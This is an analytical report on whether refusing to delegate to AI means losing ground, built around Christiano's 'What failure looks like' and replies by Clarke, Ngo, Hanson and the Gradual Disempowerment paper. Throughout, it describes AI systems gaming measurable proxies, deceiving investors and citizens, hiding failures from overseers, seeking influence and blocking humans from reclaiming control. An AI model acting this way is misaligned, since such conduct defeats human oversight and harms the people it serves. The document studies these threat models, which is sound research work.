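# Does refusing to delegate to AI mean losing? The competitive step in Paul Christiano's 2019 "What failure looks like"

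## What the 2019 essay says about refusing to delegate

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* is a short essay on how advanced AI could go badly wrong. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, posted it on the online forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. He thought failure would probably look different from the stereotyped AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He described the alternative in two parts. In Part I, "You get what you measure", societies use machine learning to pursue measurable targets, and people gradually lose control over where the world is going. In Part II, AI systems start to seek influence for themselves, and the story ends in a sudden breakdown.

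Christiano discusses refusal in Part I. He grants that many people would at least vaguely sense the trouble while it was going on. They could in principle keep decisions in their own hands, but he explains in part of one sentence that this would not save them, because states that try it fall behind. In this report, *delegation* means handing decisions to AI systems that developers chose for their scores on a measurable target, and *refusal* means keeping slower human judgment in a role where such systems are available. The refusal claim is that whoever refuses loses ground to those who delegate. Later readers have stated this claim more fully than the essay does, and the two versions are easy to confuse.

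### The argument of Part I

Christiano starts by distinguishing goals that give quick, clear feedback from goals that don't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and search for the action most likely to win his vote. Both methods need quick, clear feedback. Someone might instead want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. They won't get that feedback, because Bob may feel sure and be wrong, and that society is years off. Christiano argues that trial and error can't achieve this goal. Whoever helps Bob has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well, and they need some of that understanding even to know what to learn from new data.

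*What failure looks like* contrasts goals that are easy to measure with related goals that are hard to measure, such as winning Bob's vote and helping him decide. It lists other pairs, including reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life. One pair, increasing one's wealth on paper versus increasing one's effective control over resources, bears directly on refusing to delegate. An actor can fall behind in paper wealth while holding steady in effective control, or the other way round.

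Measurable goals are already easier to pursue, and institutions already favor them. Machine learning widens the gap between these goals and ones that are hard to measure, because it tries a huge number of strategies, or searches a huge space of possible actions, and keeps whatever scores best. More computing power and data improve the results, but the search needs a score to select on. Christiano therefore expects machine learning to push hardest on the measurable side of each pair, adding to the existing institutional preference for it.

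Christiano writes that people who think and talk about the future they want are now a powerful force in steering it. He expects human reasoning to become "weaker and weaker compared to new forms of reasoning honed by trial-and-error", until powerful optimization for measurable goals sets society's course. The decline he predicts is relative, so people may reason as well as they do now, or better, and still lose their influence over the future.

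People try to harness the new power through proxies, a proxy being a measurable stand-in for what someone actually wants. Christiano gives four examples:

- Profit stands in for the value that a corporation delivers to consumers. Eventually the way to raise it is mostly to manipulate consumers, capture regulators, extort and steal.
- Investors own shares in these increasingly profitable corporations and sometimes try to do something in the world with the money. Their advisors manipulate them into thinking that they have had an effect.
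- Law enforcement drives down complaints and drives up the reported sense of security, in the end by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens.
- Legislators get laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually that seeming depends on damaging the public's ability to perceive the problems at all.

Each of these proxies is a fair guide while the pressure to improve it is mild. Under heavy pressure it stops being one, because there are usually easier ways to change a number than to produce what it once tracked.

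For a while, repairs work. People notice the abuse, improve the proxy and impose some ad hoc restriction. Christiano expects this to stop because the system will grow too complex for people to fix by reasoning about it. They will have to fix it by trial and error, which again requires something easy to measure. He gives no worked example, but the police case can be extended. Suppose a city finds that complaints fell because officers discouraged them, so it bans the practice and surveys residents instead. The survey answers improve, for reasons nobody can trace. The city then buys a second AI system to audit the first, and it must use some score to choose among the auditing systems on offer. It now has the same problem with the auditor, though the problem may take longer to show. In the last step of the argument, large-scale attempts at repair meet opposition from "the collective optimization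 of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Christiano does not explain how that opposition arises, and this is the least developed step in Part I.

Christiano also doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The broader public pushes for reform, but mostly in unhelpful directions. Educated people reasonably disagree, since people really are getting richer for a while and the forces at work resemble familiar ones such as corporate lobbying. Part I ends with human values as only one fairly weak influence among many on the long-run future.

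### What Christiano states, what he implies and what readers added

Only one sentence in Part I describes anyone refusing to delegate. Some states "may really put on the brakes", Christiano writes, "but they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He hedges about whether states will brake, but not about whether those that do will fall behind. He gives no figure or mechanism for this claim. He also doesn't specify what braking consists of, which could be anything from a ban on training large models to a rule that judges must be human. A state that kept human judges but automated its weapons laboratories would be refusing in one role and delegating in another, and Christiano doesn't say whether such a state would fall behind.

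Christiano adds at the end of the same sentence that "appear to be prosperous" is itself one of the measurable goals the system is optimizing for. So some of the delegating states' lead may be only apparent. This makes refusal politically harder, because voters in the braking state compare their lives with a flattering picture of life elsewhere. It also weakens the economic half of the claim, since a state can trail a neighbor by more in published statistics than in anything its citizens would care about. The military half is harder to discount this way, though an army that hasn't been tested in a fight can also look stronger than it is.

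Near the end of Part I, Christiano uses the language of competition in a different sense, writing that human reasoning "gradually stops being able to compete with sophisticated, systematized manipulation and deception". Here people's judgment competes with the techniques used to influence it, and a person can lose whether or not they use AI themselves. Someone else's AI system can persuade Bob even if he has none of his own. The investors in the list of proxies have delegated thoroughly and win in every market, but they have lost the ability to do anything with their winnings. "Refuse and lose" is therefore only half of what Christiano believes, since on this account the people who delegate also lose, by a different route.

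Christiano says little about what happens to firms that refuse to delegate. In Part I, corporations pursue profit, and he implies that if manipulation and regulatory capture are what eventually makes money, a firm that abstains will presumably earn less. He does not say that a firm that refuses goes bankrupt, loses its investors, or loses its customers to rivals. Part I does not supply the premises these conclusions would need about how much of a firm's profit depends on the decisions in question, how quickly customers respond, and how long owners accept a lower return. He also does not say what happens to a mayor, police chief or private person who declines to delegate. The closest he comes to describing a general pressure is his remark that machine learning will amplify "existing institutional and social dynamics" in favor of measurable goals, but he does not list those dynamics.

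Sam Clarke's *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020) filled in much of this. It proposed five mechanisms that could make the world of Part I permanent, and the first is the pressure on those who refuse to use AI. Most actors, he argued, have short-term objectives such as profit or re-election. Even those who understand that proxies fail will probably fall behind on these objectives if they decline to use AI, and so lose influence, because competitors beat them or voters remove them. Clarke calls this a collective action problem, in which each actor gains by doing something that leaves them all worse off when they all do it.

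Clarke's claim is wider than Christiano's, because it covers firms and politicians as well as states and includes a mechanism. His contemporary example is a police chief who realizes that predictive software is producing perverse results but feels unable to drop it, because reported crime in the department would probably rise and the chief's career would suffer. The example shows how an official can feel bound to a tool he distrusts, but the threat is to the chief's career, not the department's survival. It is also unclear whether dropping the software would be better. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that if people had to choose between less crime with a biased algorithm and more crime, at higher cost, with only human bias, they might on reflection choose the algorithm. Clarke accepted the point. He labeled the whole piece his best guess.

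Richard Ngo (2021), in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, also read Part I as an argument about competition, which he disputed. On his reading, a corporation that does without AI tuned to short-term profit might go bankrupt or anger its shareholders, and officials might face similar pressure from legislators and voters. Christiano replied in the comments that he had not assumed competition would get fiercer. In his story, measurable goals become easier to pursue, and organizations that pursue them outcompete the rest. Ngo later added a note to his post saying that the reading he had disputed did not seem to be the intended one.

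The exchange shows that the idea of refusal is ambiguous. A firm can fall behind because it declines a tool that would have helped it with any goal. It can also fall behind while using the tool freely, because its goal is hard to measure and the tool helps little with such goals. The sentence about states suggests the first kind of loss, and the general argument of Part I supports the second. Evidence about firms that adopt AI late is relevant mainly to the first.

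### Three ways to lose

"Losing" covers at least three different outcomes in these texts.

The most drastic way to lose is to be eliminated, as when a firm closes, an army is beaten, or a politician leaves office. Clarke has this in mind for politicians, and perhaps for firms. Christiano never predicts it for anyone who refuses to delegate, although a state that has fallen far enough behind militarily risks it.

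A milder outcome is a shrinking share of the world's resources. Suppose an actor controls half of them, and over some decades its holdings double while the world's total grows tenfold. The actor is then twice as rich but controls only a tenth of the total, so its relative influence, meaning its share of control over resources and the future, has fallen sharply. The phrase "fall behind" fits this outcome best, as does the end of Part I, where people are richer than they were and their values are one force among many. Many firms and states that refuse to delegate could survive indefinitely in such a world, but they would count against Christiano's argument only if they kept their share.

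People can also lose by being misled without noticing. The investor with the manipulative advisors and the citizen with the false sense of security both believe they are doing well, and every figure they see supports that belief. This happens first to those who delegate, because they have handed over the means of noticing. Refusing to delegate might protect against it in part. A city that still sends people door to door to ask about burglaries can check its own statistics, and it could be safer than its neighbors while looking worse on paper.

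The claim that refusing to delegate means losing can be true in one of these senses and false in another. It is weakest as a prediction of elimination, for which the essay gives almost no support, and most plausible as a prediction about shares. If delegation mainly brings the third kind of loss, those who refuse may even do better than those who delegate, for as long as they can withstand looking worse.

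### The conditions on the story

Christiano's claim about refusing to delegate depends on several conditions, mainly that intent alignment fails. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he defined an AI system as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers motive but not competence, so a system that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them is still aligned. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he used the narrower name "intent alignment" for the same property. If people solve that problem, an operator can have a system pursue what he actually wants, even if it is hard to measure, and delegation no longer means settling for a proxy. Christiano offered Part I as an account of what happens if they do not solve it. In the exchange with Ngo, he said he thought techniques for getting AI to pursue hard-to-measure goals would most likely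 succeed.

He also assumes that AI systems are deployed reasonably broadly, across corporations, police forces and legislatures. Clarke goes further and supposes that AI runs a very large fraction of the economy, but admits in a footnote that Christiano never says so explicitly in the essay.

Christiano writes that fast progress makes the problems worse, but that he would be scared even with several years to adjust, so the problems don't strictly require rapid change. If progress is extremely fast, broad deployment becomes unlikely and the trouble happens inside a single AI laboratory, with essentially no braking states. But his claim that states that put on the brakes will "rapidly" fall behind depends on fast growth. If two economies start at the same size and one grows at 3 percent a year while the braking one grows at 1 percent, the faster one is about 22 percent larger after a decade,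 a gap that a stubborn government could live with. If the faster one grows at 30 percent and the braking one at 3, the faster one is ten times as large after a decade. Christiano told Ngo that he thought a massive acceleration of growth was quite likely and had assumed it in the story without arguing for it there. He said the story would justifiably sound very different to a reader who did not share that assumption.

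## The case that those who refuse lose ground

The refusal claim requires only that those who delegate increase their resources somewhat faster than those who don't, over a long time, even if nobody goes bankrupt. Christiano made the claim in this form in his 2021 comments under Ngo's post and gave a reason that the essay leaves out. He wrote that firms, governments and people pursue a mix of objectives, only some of which are easy to measure, and that those who pursue the easily measured ones succeed more and so come to control a growing share of all resources.

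Groups with hard-to-measure goals can lose ground simply because machine learning widens the advantage of groups whose goals are easy to measure. Suppose one charity wants to get more children vaccinated, and another wants to help the people of a town think more carefully about politics. The vaccination charity already has an advantage, since it can count injections and drop the campaigns that don't work. If both charities get the same machine learning tools, the vaccination charity can test ten thousand ways of approaching parents and keep the best. The other can test ten thousand ways of running a discussion evening, but it can rank them only by something like attendance, which isn't what it cares about. Donors like to see results, so each year a few more of them give to vaccination. The vaccination charity ends up with most of the money, even though neither charity is trying harder than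 before to beat the other.

Ngo objected that an organization that chases a number can ruin itself, for example by growing its revenue unsustainably. Christiano answered that earning more money, gaining users and surviving over the long term are also easy to measure, and that firms use the smooth progression from short-run measures to these long-run ones. He added, without elaborating, that the advantage works "primarily via internal coherence / stability".

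A plausible explanation is that a score keeps an organization pursuing the same goal when its people change. A new manager at the vaccination charity can find out in an afternoon which teams are doing well. At the other charity, each new director has to decide again what counts as careful thinking about politics, and has no figure to settle disagreements among staff. After thirty years the vaccination charity is probably still vaccinating, while the other may have become a debating club or a local newspaper. If this is right, organizations with measurable goals had an advantage long before machine learning, and there should be historical evidence of it. The only evidence Christiano gives in the exchange is his impression that non-profits do better at goals that a bottom-line metric can capture.

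### What a gap in growth does to shares

A modest gap in growth rates can eventually erase a large lead. Suppose refusers hold 90 units of the world's resources and delegators hold 10, and that refusers' holdings grow by 3 percent a year and delegators' by 8 percent. The ratio of delegators' holdings to refusers' starts at one ninth and is multiplied by 1.08/1.03 each year, so the two groups are equal after ln 9 / ln(1.08/1.03) years, or about 46. By then refusers hold almost four times what they started with. If delegators' holdings grow by 30 percent a year instead, the groups are equal after about 9 years, and refusers hold only about a third more than they started with.

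| Year | Refusers' holdings | Delegators' holdings (8% growth) | Refusers' share | Refusers' share if delegators grow 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 121 | 22 | 85% | 47% |
| 20 | 163 | 47 | 78% | 8% |
| 50 | 395 | 469 | 46% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 1,730 | 22,000 | 7% | effectively none |

Refusers get richer in every row. In year 20 of the slower case, they are 80 percent richer than when they started and still own 78 percent of all wealth. Someone looking at them then might reasonably conclude that refusing had done them little harm, and could easily overlook that their share had fallen from 90 percent.

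Starting shares matter much less than the gap in growth rates. If delegators begin with 1 percent of resources instead of 10, they catch up after about 97 years instead of 46 in the slower case, and after about 20 years instead of 9 in the faster one. If delegators grow at 4 percent and refusers at 3, catching up takes more than two centuries.

Refusers can also lose share when delegation makes everyone richer. Christiano told Ngo that he fully expected AI to bring people large benefits, and that his argument concerned relative influence over the very long term. Suppose delegators' inventions spill over, so that refusers grow at 6 percent and delegators at 11. The delegators then catch up after about 48 years, hardly later than before, though the refusers are by that time about sixteen times richer than at the start.

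The example depends on several assumptions, each of which could fail. First, delegators reinvest all their gains. If they spend half of the extra five points on houses and holidays, their holdings grow at 5.5 percent and take about 92 years to catch up. Second, the gap in growth rates persists. If delegating instead brings a one-time improvement that takes ten years to work through, both groups then grow at 3 percent and refusers keep 85 percent for good. Third, refusers never copy delegators. If they start delegating after twenty years and also grow at 8 percent, they keep their 78 percent, although nobody is refusing any more. Fourth, nobody taxes the delegators. To hold shares constant, a government would have to take five eighths of delegators' gains every year in the slower case and nine tenths in the faster one, assuming it spent the money without adding to either group's holdings.

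A growth rate of 30 percent is closer to Christiano's picture than 8 percent. On AXRP he said his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labor obsolete. He expected the economy to be growing several times faster than today when that period began. Under those conditions a refuser has a few years to notice, argue and respond, whereas 8 percent growth would allow decades.

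### Refusing alone and refusing together

In the growth example, refusers act as one bloc. In practice each firm or state decides for itself, and Clarke's first mechanism, the collective action problem, explains why they might all delegate even if most would prefer that nobody did.

Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to delegate to AI or refuse. The table gives invented percentages for how much control over the future each state ends up with. Where the two figures add up to less than 100, the rest has gone to AI systems that pursue proxies.

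| | B refuses | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 60 |
| **A delegates** | A 60, B 30 | A 35, B 35 |

State A does better by delegating, whatever State B does. If B refuses, A gets 60 instead of 50, and if B delegates, A gets 35 instead of 30. The same holds for B, so both delegate and each gets 35, though each would have had 50 if both had refused. The claim that refusers lose is therefore true of a state that refuses alone, which gets 30, but not of two states that refuse together. The two states are equally strong relative to each other whether both delegate or both refuse, so a government that watches only the balance between them will not see the loss.

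Small changes to the numbers change the problem, and much of the disagreement about refusal is about which numbers are right. If the state that refuses alone kept 40 instead of 30, it would do better to keep refusing after its rival had delegated, because delegating too would leave it with 35. If delegating alone brought a state only 45, neither would want to delegate first, and the two could refuse together on trust, without enforcement. If the AI systems did what their operators wanted and nothing was lost to proxies, both states would keep 50 after delegating. The dilemma arises only if a state loses substantially by refusing alone, gains substantially by delegating alone, and loses substantially when everyone delegates.

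Clarke's example of a police chief who distrusts his predictive software but feels unable to drop it is only loosely a collective action problem. The software is also cheaper than hiring staff to think through whether the policing is fair, so each department keeps it. In a collective action problem, one department's choice has to make things harder for another, and Clarke doesn't say how it does. The most likely way is that mayors judge their police chiefs against chiefs in similar cities. A chief who dropped the software alone would then look bad, but if all the chiefs dropped it together, they would look much as they do now.

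His New Zealand example is stronger. In the Musket Wars, a series of conflicts between Māori tribes in the early nineteenth century, tribes fought with guns bought from the British, partly with land. Clarke writes that each tribe was better off trading, because guns and metal tools were valuable in war and work and tribes without guns suffered devastating defeats, but that the tribes together were worse off. By his account, the British bought over 30 percent of New Zealand in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and the land let more settlers come. So a tribe that refused alone risked destruction, while the gains from all the trading went largely to a third party whose aims differed from those of every tribe. These gains correspond to the 30 percent in the table that nobody steers, except that the British controlled them.

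Clarke also uses the spread of farming, which is closer to the growth example. He reports an argument that early farmers were less healthy than foragers, with more epidemics, more physical strain and a poorer diet, though scholars dispute some of the evidence. But farming could feed more people on the same land, so farming communities grew, and their numbers gave them political and military power. Clarke says, citing Samuel Bowles, that they displaced the foragers.

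Clarke is cautious about using these analogies as evidence. He chose cases where the mechanism had operated, and he lists searching for cases where it had not as future work. Without that search, we can't tell whether the tribes without guns were typical of those who refuse a powerful technology or among the worst placed. Muskets are also an extreme counterpart to delegation because, unlike a rival's better scheduling software, they can be used directly against people who lack them.

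Those who refuse probably lose more the longer they wait. Clarke describes a world where AI systems do most of the work of doctors, lawyers and managers, and the schools that trained people for these jobs have closed to save money. A society that wanted to go back would no longer have people trained to do the work. Asked on AXRP why people couldn't take back work they had handed to AI, Christiano began with the same difficulty. He said that if AI is the efficient way to get things done and nothing else comes close, people have no "nice way to opt out", and agreeing to do it together might be very hard. His other reason was that a large enough collection of AI systems could stop them. In the table, the figure for the state that refuses alone might be 40 in the first year and 5 in the thirtieth.

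### When people could keep their share

Six months after the essay, Christiano asked what it would take for people to keep their influence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he imagines that unaligned AI, meaning AI that wants something other than what people want, controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. One might hope that humans would end up with at least 99 percent of the future, and Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher, had given an argument for this. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry each group can expect to end up with as much as the AI, so together they can expect 99 percent.

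The argument works only if humans can do what the AI does. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" here means copying. If an unaligned AI makes money by running a company a certain way, an AI that works for people can run a company the same way and pay the money into a different account.

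This makes the refusal claim more exact. In the growth example, if the group with a 90 percent share copies the other group's methods, it also grows at 8 percent a year and keeps its share. A gap in growth can last only if one group can't or won't copy the other. Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption might fail, and several directly concern people who refuse.

The one he considers most important is failure to align AI. If every very capable AI wanted paperclips, building one would help only people who wanted paperclips. The people in Part I of the essay face a milder version of this problem. They can build AI that pursues measurable targets well, but not AI that pursues what they actually want. They could copy the delegators' method, but they would get the same results.

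Christiano also considers people who care how they get their resources. An actor without such scruples could pull ahead of them, and if the scruples are strong, he thinks his assumption probably fails "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". Many people who refuse to delegate to AI have such scruples. A police chief who won't use software he believes is unfair, or a company that won't manipulate its customers, could copy its rivals but chooses not to. Christiano guesses that such complications won't matter much quantitatively, because most short-term preferences are compatible with defending oneself and gathering resources, but he says he isn't confident.

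Ordinary consumption can have a similar effect. If the AI that holds 1 percent of resources devotes everything to influencing the future, and humans devote only a tenth of what they have and spend the rest on living, the AI could end up with around 10 percent of the influence. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage and thinks a majority might recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers.

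Another item on Christiano's list resembles the argument he later made to Ngo. If large groups work much more effectively when they pursue some generalized form of a short-term metric, society might end up optimizing for such metrics regardless of what its members want. In 2019 this worried him less than AI alignment did, because he thought institutions were still considerably weaker than the humans in them. In his view, a company of ten thousand people does antisocial things mostly because influential humans want the money. If that remains true, the advantage of pursuing measurable goals goes to particular people, and ordinary politics can constrain them.

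He concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is a good enough approximation that one can act as if it were and then examine how it might fail. He adds that a large coalition of humans isn't limited to copying, because "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". This is a problem for the refusal claim. In the growth example, refusers hold most of the world's resources for 46 years, during which they could tax the delegators, regulate them or forbid what they do. Refusers lose only if they fail to use this power while they have it. If delegators grow at 30 percent, refusers have nine years to agree on what to do. The fast case is dangerous mainly because legislatures and treaties take years, not because of the arithmetic of shares.

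Wei Dai, whose comments had shaped several items on Christiano's list, doubted that copying would work even with well-behaved AI. He argued that an AI that respects its user's current preferences may do worse in the long run, because users sometimes don't understand a subtle strategy well enough to want it copied. The AI will then pass the strategy up, while an unaligned rival uses it. Christiano replied that he had in mind something closer to making the user money and keeping the user in control of the company and its profits, not preferences as narrow as starting a particular car company. They argued through a long series of comments without much agreement. The dispute matters here because a person who delegates but insists on approving each important step is refusing in part, and may lose some ground as a result.

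Rohin Shah agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep their share, but he was unsure how they would get into that position. In the scenarios that worried him, people failed to solve alignment and deployed the systems anyway, and he expected the unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources.

### The argument in its 2025 form

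Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest later statement of the case in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which cites Christiano. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well in large part because they need people. Firms need workers, and workers' wages make them customers whom other firms want to please. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and must keep them at least minimally content. If AI can do all of this work, these institutions will no longer need people and will lose much of their reason to look after anybody. The paper expects decision-makers at every level to face pressure to reduce human involvement, and says that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

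They give more reasons than Christiano did for a lasting gap in growth between delegators and refusers. Some are reasons for delegators to grow faster. AI systems may make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors will prefer firms that can expand by copying AI. Employers must also meet minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, and few comparable burdens fall on AI. Another reason is that refusers may grow more slowly because they can't find workers. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it and firms stop paying for the training, even before AI can do the job. A hospital that wants to keep human radiologists then has trouble finding any.

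Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that use humans for defense, economic development or regulation might be at a disadvantage against rivals that hand more of this work to AI, and that being first may bring large advantages in military technology and diplomacy.

Kulveit and colleagues also challenge the idea that a majority could simply step in. They argue that firms that profit from replacing workers will use their growing wealth to influence the state, making it harder for people to use the state to protect their position in the economy. Remedies can also weaken citizens' influence over the state. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens come to depend on the government instead of funding it, so it has less reason to listen to them. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens. In the growth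 example, the refusers' power to tax shrinks faster than their share of resources.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, the shrinking share that Part I of Christiano's essay describes, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen, for example, if AI systems can outbid people for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment is a much stronger claim, and it also assumes that the growing sector competes for the same scarce things people need and that nothing protects people's access to them.

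The largest difference from the 2019 argument is that Christiano's story assumes alignment fails, while Kulveit and colleagues think that solving alignment would not be enough. Every AI system could follow its instructions faithfully while the economy and the state as a whole drifted away from human interests. Christiano's car-company reply suggests the objection that someone with a faithful AI system can tell it to keep him in control. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that this would make him less competitive, since they write that companies that keep strict human oversight would likely be at a significant disadvantage against companies willing to cede substantial control. If so, each owner faces the choice in the payoff table even with a perfectly loyal system, and the owners who insist on understanding what their company is doing fall behind. If a loyal system can keep its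 owner informed and in charge with little loss of competitiveness, the argument becomes much weaker for anyone who owns such a system, though not for people whose only asset was their labor. The case for displacement depends most on the size of this disadvantage, which nobody in this exchange estimates.

Kulveit and colleagues support their claim of displacement mostly with arguments. They cite figures such as the roughly 60 percent of American output that has gone to labor for over a century to show how much the economy currently depends on people, but they don't measure how quickly a firm loses ground when it keeps humans in charge. The body of their paper is also more careful than its summary. In the body, firms "would likely" be at a disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive", and states "might" be, while in the summary those who resist "will" be displaced.

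A more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines this paper together with another gradual scenario. It finds that such accounts assume, sometimes without stating it, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The growth example makes the same assumption, since its gap never closes. If progress in AI stalls for a few decades, or if late adopters can buy cheaply what early adopters paid a lot for, delegating brings a one-time gain, and refusers who have slipped from 90 percent to 85 stay at 85.

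## The case that refusing is affordable

Some of Christiano's critics argue that people who keep relying on human judgment lose little by it, or that enough people could agree to restrain those who delegate to AI. Others argue that delegating does people no great harm. If delegating is harmless, refusing may put people at as large a competitive disadvantage as Christiano says, but that hardly matters because nobody has a reason to refuse.

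### How hard competition presses

In 2021 Ngo accepted that firms might feel some pressure to use AI tuned to measurable targets, but he doubted that the pressure was strong, especially outside business. He could not see what would make a police department give AI enough power to deceive and coerce people against the department's wishes. He thought voters don't watch politicians closely enough to force them to pass only laws that win elections, and that the police, the military and the civil service are hard to change through public opinion. He concluded that most key institutions are "near-invulnerable" to over-optimization. He also expected useful AI to make societies rich enough to overlook huge inefficiencies.

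Ngo disputes the assumption that an organization will be punished for performing below its best. For example, a police department that solves fewer burglaries than it could doesn't lose its city to a better department in a neighboring city.

Firms are more exposed, but Ngo pointed to their slack, meaning spare resources that let an organization survive while performing below its best. He wrote that the biggest technology companies often have several hundred billion dollars in cash. He added that governments can punish companies fairly easily, since even the largest can do little once politicians and the public turn against them. Governments already regulate finance, health care and education heavily to prevent harms much smaller than those Christiano predicts.

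Christiano replied that he disagreed "fairly strongly" about the extent and nature of competition, but that this didn't seem central. He didn't say what he thought Ngo had got wrong, so Ngo's point about slack went unanswered. But that point is about whether a company survives, while Christiano's claim is about how large a share it keeps. The owners of a rich company also have to agree to spend its cash on keeping slower human judgment, and Ngo remarked that shareholders tend to feel less moral responsibility for a company's behavior than others involved in it.

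The argument from regulation assumes that regulators can see the harm. In Part I, corporations capture their regulators, and police forces hide their own failures. Ngo asked how a police AI could stop surveys and studies from revealing those failures. It would have to outwit people actively looking for them, which takes general reasoning and long-range planning, and he didn't expect systems trained on a narrow measurable target to have either. Christiano answered that he never meant to limit the story to narrow systems, and that the AI in Part I has a detailed understanding of the world. This answers Ngo's objection, but the story then assumes more, because it requires AI that is both very capable and misaligned.

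Ngo was unsure how much the fear of falling behind other countries adds to the pressure to delegate. He wrote that the United States didn't seem very concerned about falling behind China. Even in a new cold war, he expected military advantage to come from a few pivotal technologies, which a country could develop without reorganizing its society around AI. A government determined to grow faster would also have reason to supervise its markets more closely, which would curb some of the harmful competition. Christiano disputed only the remark about China, saying that American policy-makers, especially in the defense establishment, rank the concern quite high. He didn't respond to the suggestion that a state could automate its weapons research and limit automation elsewhere, which is the more serious challenge to his sentence about states.

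Ngo expected people to stop using technology in ways that turn out to be terrible, and to try harder the worse the results are. He asked why they couldn't keep working on alignment and replace bad systems with better ones later. Christiano replied that they could keep working and keep failing, because the problem is very hard or because the effort is poor. He thought it quite possible that nobody would invest heavily until five or ten years before growth became explosive, which would leave too little time. His reply is much weaker if growth doesn't accelerate like that.

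### What decides success

Ngo's most important objection is that pursuing measured goals gives an organization an advantage only where success is "determined by people paying attention to easily-measured metrics, and not by reality". A company that trains its employees to hold beliefs that check out on simple tests will lose to a company whose employees think in useful ways. The worrying case is an organization whose fate depends on politicians who look only at the figures. Ngo saw little danger even there, since politicians ignore most of what economists tell them about raising GDP, even though GDP is easy to measure.

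Ngo challenges the assumption that a better score brings more resources. Christiano replies that making money and surviving for a long time are also easy to measure. That reply concedes something to Ngo, because it means fewer refusers lose. A bank might keep human loan officers because it believes they spot bad borrowers whom an automated system would miss. If it is right, it earns more over twenty years, and Christiano would count it as successfully pursuing a measurable goal. Another bank might keep its loan officers because it thinks a struggling shopkeeper should be able to explain himself to a person. That benefit doesn't appear in its accounts to offset the cost of keeping them.

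Ngo's objection applies to a bank that refuses to delegate because human judgment works better. But a bank is still at a competitive disadvantage if it refuses because it values something its accounts don't measure, and Christiano is mainly worried about values of that sort.

Ngo also argued that economies grow mainly through innovation and exploration, which are hard to measure. He thought firms would have to push every measured target as far as possible only if technology stagnated. In that case they would also have time to collect enough data for trial and error to work well, whereas rapid progress in AI would make much of the old data useless. This is awkward for Christiano's argument, in which those who refuse to delegate fall behind *rapidly* only if growth is fast.

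Christiano gave part of an answer elsewhere in the same exchange, where he said that trial and error is only how people pick an AI system, while "the system understands what it's doing". Such a system could handle an unfamiliar market roughly as an able employee would. Whether it would keep pursuing a measured target in unfamiliar conditions depends on what AI learns from feedback, which the two men also disagreed about.

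Ngo questioned whether a falling share of influence is bad in itself. He compared Christiano's argument to one that somebody might have made a few centuries ago about human muscle losing out to machines. Machines won that contest completely, and people benefited. Christiano replied that he saw no way for physical power to serve some long-term goals and not others, whereas automated reasoning may serve some goals much better than others. This reply depends on AI favoring measurable goals, so it can't be used to show that AI does favor them.

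### Hanson and the economics of agents

The economist Robin Hanson questioned a different assumption, that people end up worse off by delegating to very capable AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) treats Part I as a story about agents, meaning anyone paid to act for someone else, the principal. When the principal can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent may collect extra pay, which economists call agency rents. Hanson expects these rents to grow roughly in proportion to the work done, so people who get twice as much done with AI would lose about twice as much to their agents and still be better off.

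Economists have found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide their actions or coordinate with one another. According to Hanson, they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still produce only modest rents. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing ministers to run the kingdom would be worse off, on average, if the candidates were more capable.

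If Hanson is right, the two rival states in the payoff table would lose little if both delegated, so there would be no dilemma. But this doesn't support refusing to delegate, since a child who dismissed the able ministers and ran the treasury alone would presumably do badly.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his story implied enormous rents. He said it didn't. In his account, ordinary rents make AI systems collectively richer, and humans, who used to be the only superpower, gain a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless a conflict follows. But humans, he wrote, also "care about our fraction of influence over the future". Hanson had mentioned a similar worry, that useful AIs might save their earnings and come to control most capital,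 but set it aside as well known and not what Christiano feared.

Carlier and Davidson still found Hanson's reading reasonable, since the essay's remark that people will be getting richer "for a while" suggests they later get poorer. They also explained why economists' models would leave out the loss Christiano has in mind. If an agent saves her pay, buys a gun and later shoots her employer, the shooting doesn't count as an agency rent.

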